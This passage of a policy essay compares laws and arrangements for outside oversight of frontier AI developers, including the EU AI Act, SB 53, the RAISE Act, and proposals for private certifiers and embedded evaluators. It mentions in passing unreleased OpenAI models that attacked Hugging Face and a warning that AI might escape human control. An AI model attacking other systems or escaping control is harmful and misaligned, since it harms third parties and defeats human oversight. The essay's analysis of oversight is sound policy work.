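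The Commission can appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf, so the company does not choose its own examiner. Nothing in the American laws comes as close to the reformed system in Gujarat. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also agreed to use outside evaluators, with some exceptions, but they choose those evaluators themselves.

The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. A model that a company uses only for its own research may fall outside it, and OpenAI had not released the models that attacked Hugging Face.

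California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety policy and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they are not required to use any. An earlier draft required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the audits before passing the bill.

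New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 set maximum fines ten times as high and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the weaker terms before signing the bill.

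Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. They will be much less useful if the developers choose and pay the auditors, as companies normally do for their financial accounts.

Two California bills address auditors. The 2025 text of AB 1405 requires AI auditors to enrol with the state and lets people report their misconduct. The 2025 text of SB 813 lets the attorney general license private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary and give developers some protection in lawsuits, and they could choose which body to apply to.

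| Arrangement | What outsiders can do | Legal force | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood's inquiry at OpenAI | See part of the evidence and publish | Agreement with OpenAI | July 2026 |
| OpenAI's four assessors | See selected material and publish within limits | Agreements with OpenAI | November 2026 |
| METR inside Anthropic | See most internal systems and publish | Agreement with Anthropic | October 2026 |
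| White House Accord | See and report to a board committee | None | September 2026 |
| AB 1405 | Register auditors and receive complaints about them | Bill, 2025 text | 2027, if enacted |
| SB 813 | Inspect, certify and withdraw certification | Bill, 2025 text | No audits required |
| SB 315 | Audit developers | State legislation | Audits from 2028 |
| SB 53 | Demand reports and fine | State law | January 2026 |
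| RAISE Act | Demand reports and fine | State law | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | See, demand answers, fine and stop | EU law | Enforcement since August 2026 |

Under these rules, only the EU can order a company to withdraw a model. In America, a state attorney general who wants to stop an AI company must usually persuade a judge under a broader law, as Bonta is trying to do with OpenAI.

### Public rules or private certifiers

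Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, argued in a 2025 article that companies' internal governance cannot replace outside regulation. He had long thought it naive to expect directors to protect everyone else at the expense of the stockholders who elect them.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried to avoid this problem with unusual structures, and their experience partly supports Strine. OpenAI's board did not answer to stockholders, yet it gave in to pressure from employees and Microsoft within days. Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell short, then dropped the promise because its rivals had not made the same one. A law that bound every company would have removed that reason.

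Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, prefers a mixed system much like SB 813. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify AI developers who volunteer. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Ball argues that private bodies can hire specialists and change their standards faster than an agency can, and that competition between them will produce better methods.

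Competition among the licensed bodies could also reward leniency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many securities with top ratings failed. In Ball's scheme the government could revoke a lax body's licence, but it would first have to discover the laxity, possibly through a disaster. Joining would also be voluntary, so the most reckless company might never take part.

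The state could use private certifiers but prevent developers from choosing lenient ones by assigning certifiers at random and paying them from a common fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat. This would reduce the competition Ball values, but the people who write technical standards could still change them quickly, which is the stronger part of his argument.

### Objections to government oversight

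**Governments seek power too.** A president who can halt one company's model might use that power to favour another company or to obtain the model for himself. Governments also feel pressure to win the AI race. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The imaginary chief executive reasoned the same way about his company.

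The best answer is to give a regulator, like a trustee, only the power to stop releases, and to let courts review its decisions. These limits do not help if the government itself is in a hurry, which is a reason to keep state laws alongside federal ones.

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. In a 2009 report to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the finance professor David Beim found that the bank's examiners had become too deferential to the banks they supervised. METR's staff at Anthropic lack the legal powers and public salaries those examiners had, so they should worry about becoming too deferential as well. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, although Anthropic and OpenAI fear that it would spread their secrets.

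**Regulators lack expertise.** Amodei has offered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft before they fly, as a model for regulating AI. But the FAA left much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes killed 346 people. AI regulators will be tempted to delegate in the same way, since the companies know their models best and pay far more than governments do. The FAA could still ground the aircraft, and it did so after regulators in other countries had acted. Even a captured or ignorant agency is more useful than none if it has the power to stop a product, especially if other agencies are watching the same product.

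Lawmaking is slow. New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act eighteen months before its starting date, and Illinois's audits will begin well after the 6 to 12 months within which Amodei feared a far more dangerous swarm could appear. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares politicians to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He wants companies to set voluntary standards while legislators work, which is sensible as a stopgap. Legislators can also save time by giving an agency standing powers to inspect and halt, without trying to define every dangerous ability in advance.

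**Rules in one country don't bind competitors elsewhere.** The EU can regulate any company that sells models in Europe, and California can regulate most of the leading American companies, but neither can inspect a laboratory in China that doesn't sell in either place. China's *Global Times* dismissed Amodei's plan as an attempt to build "regulatory monopolies", Alberto reports. The limited reach of these rules is a strong objection to a total halt in one country, but a weaker one to a few extra weeks of testing, because an American company's closest competitors are mostly American and would face the same delay.

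### Leaders who ask for regulation

Amodei has asked for more outside oversight than most of his competitors. In June he called for mandatory outside testing and an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would also require embedded evaluators and set speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. He presents the proposals as a minimum and opposes any broad federal law that would override the states, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

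A leader who sincerely wants to slow down has good reason to ask for a law, because a less careful rival may overtake him if he binds only himself. A law that binds everyone would stop both him and his rivals from rushing. An agency that could block Claude would also be an external check, because Amodei could neither dismiss its officials nor rewrite its mandate.

The same law could help Amodei's company, Anthropic. A limit on the pace of AI development would tend to preserve the companies' ranking at the time it took effect, and Anthropic was near the front. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Compulsory tests also cost proportionally less for companies that already employ testers. Agreements between rivals to slow down can look like a cartel, so a government should set the limits rather than just approve what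 the companies negotiate.

Anthropic can point out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which should spare small competitors. According to Lawfare, startups dispute that these thresholds free them from the burden. Some critics also read the September essay as marketing for the coming share sale. The timing fits, but a warning that the product might escape human control seems unlikely to help sell shares.

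A rule that binds a leader can also serve his interests, and he may not know which reason led him to support it. His conduct while legislators settle the details is better evidence of his motives than his essays are. He should support letting someone else choose the evaluators, oppose exemptions that would favor his own company, and continue to support limits on the pace of AI development after a rival has taken the lead.
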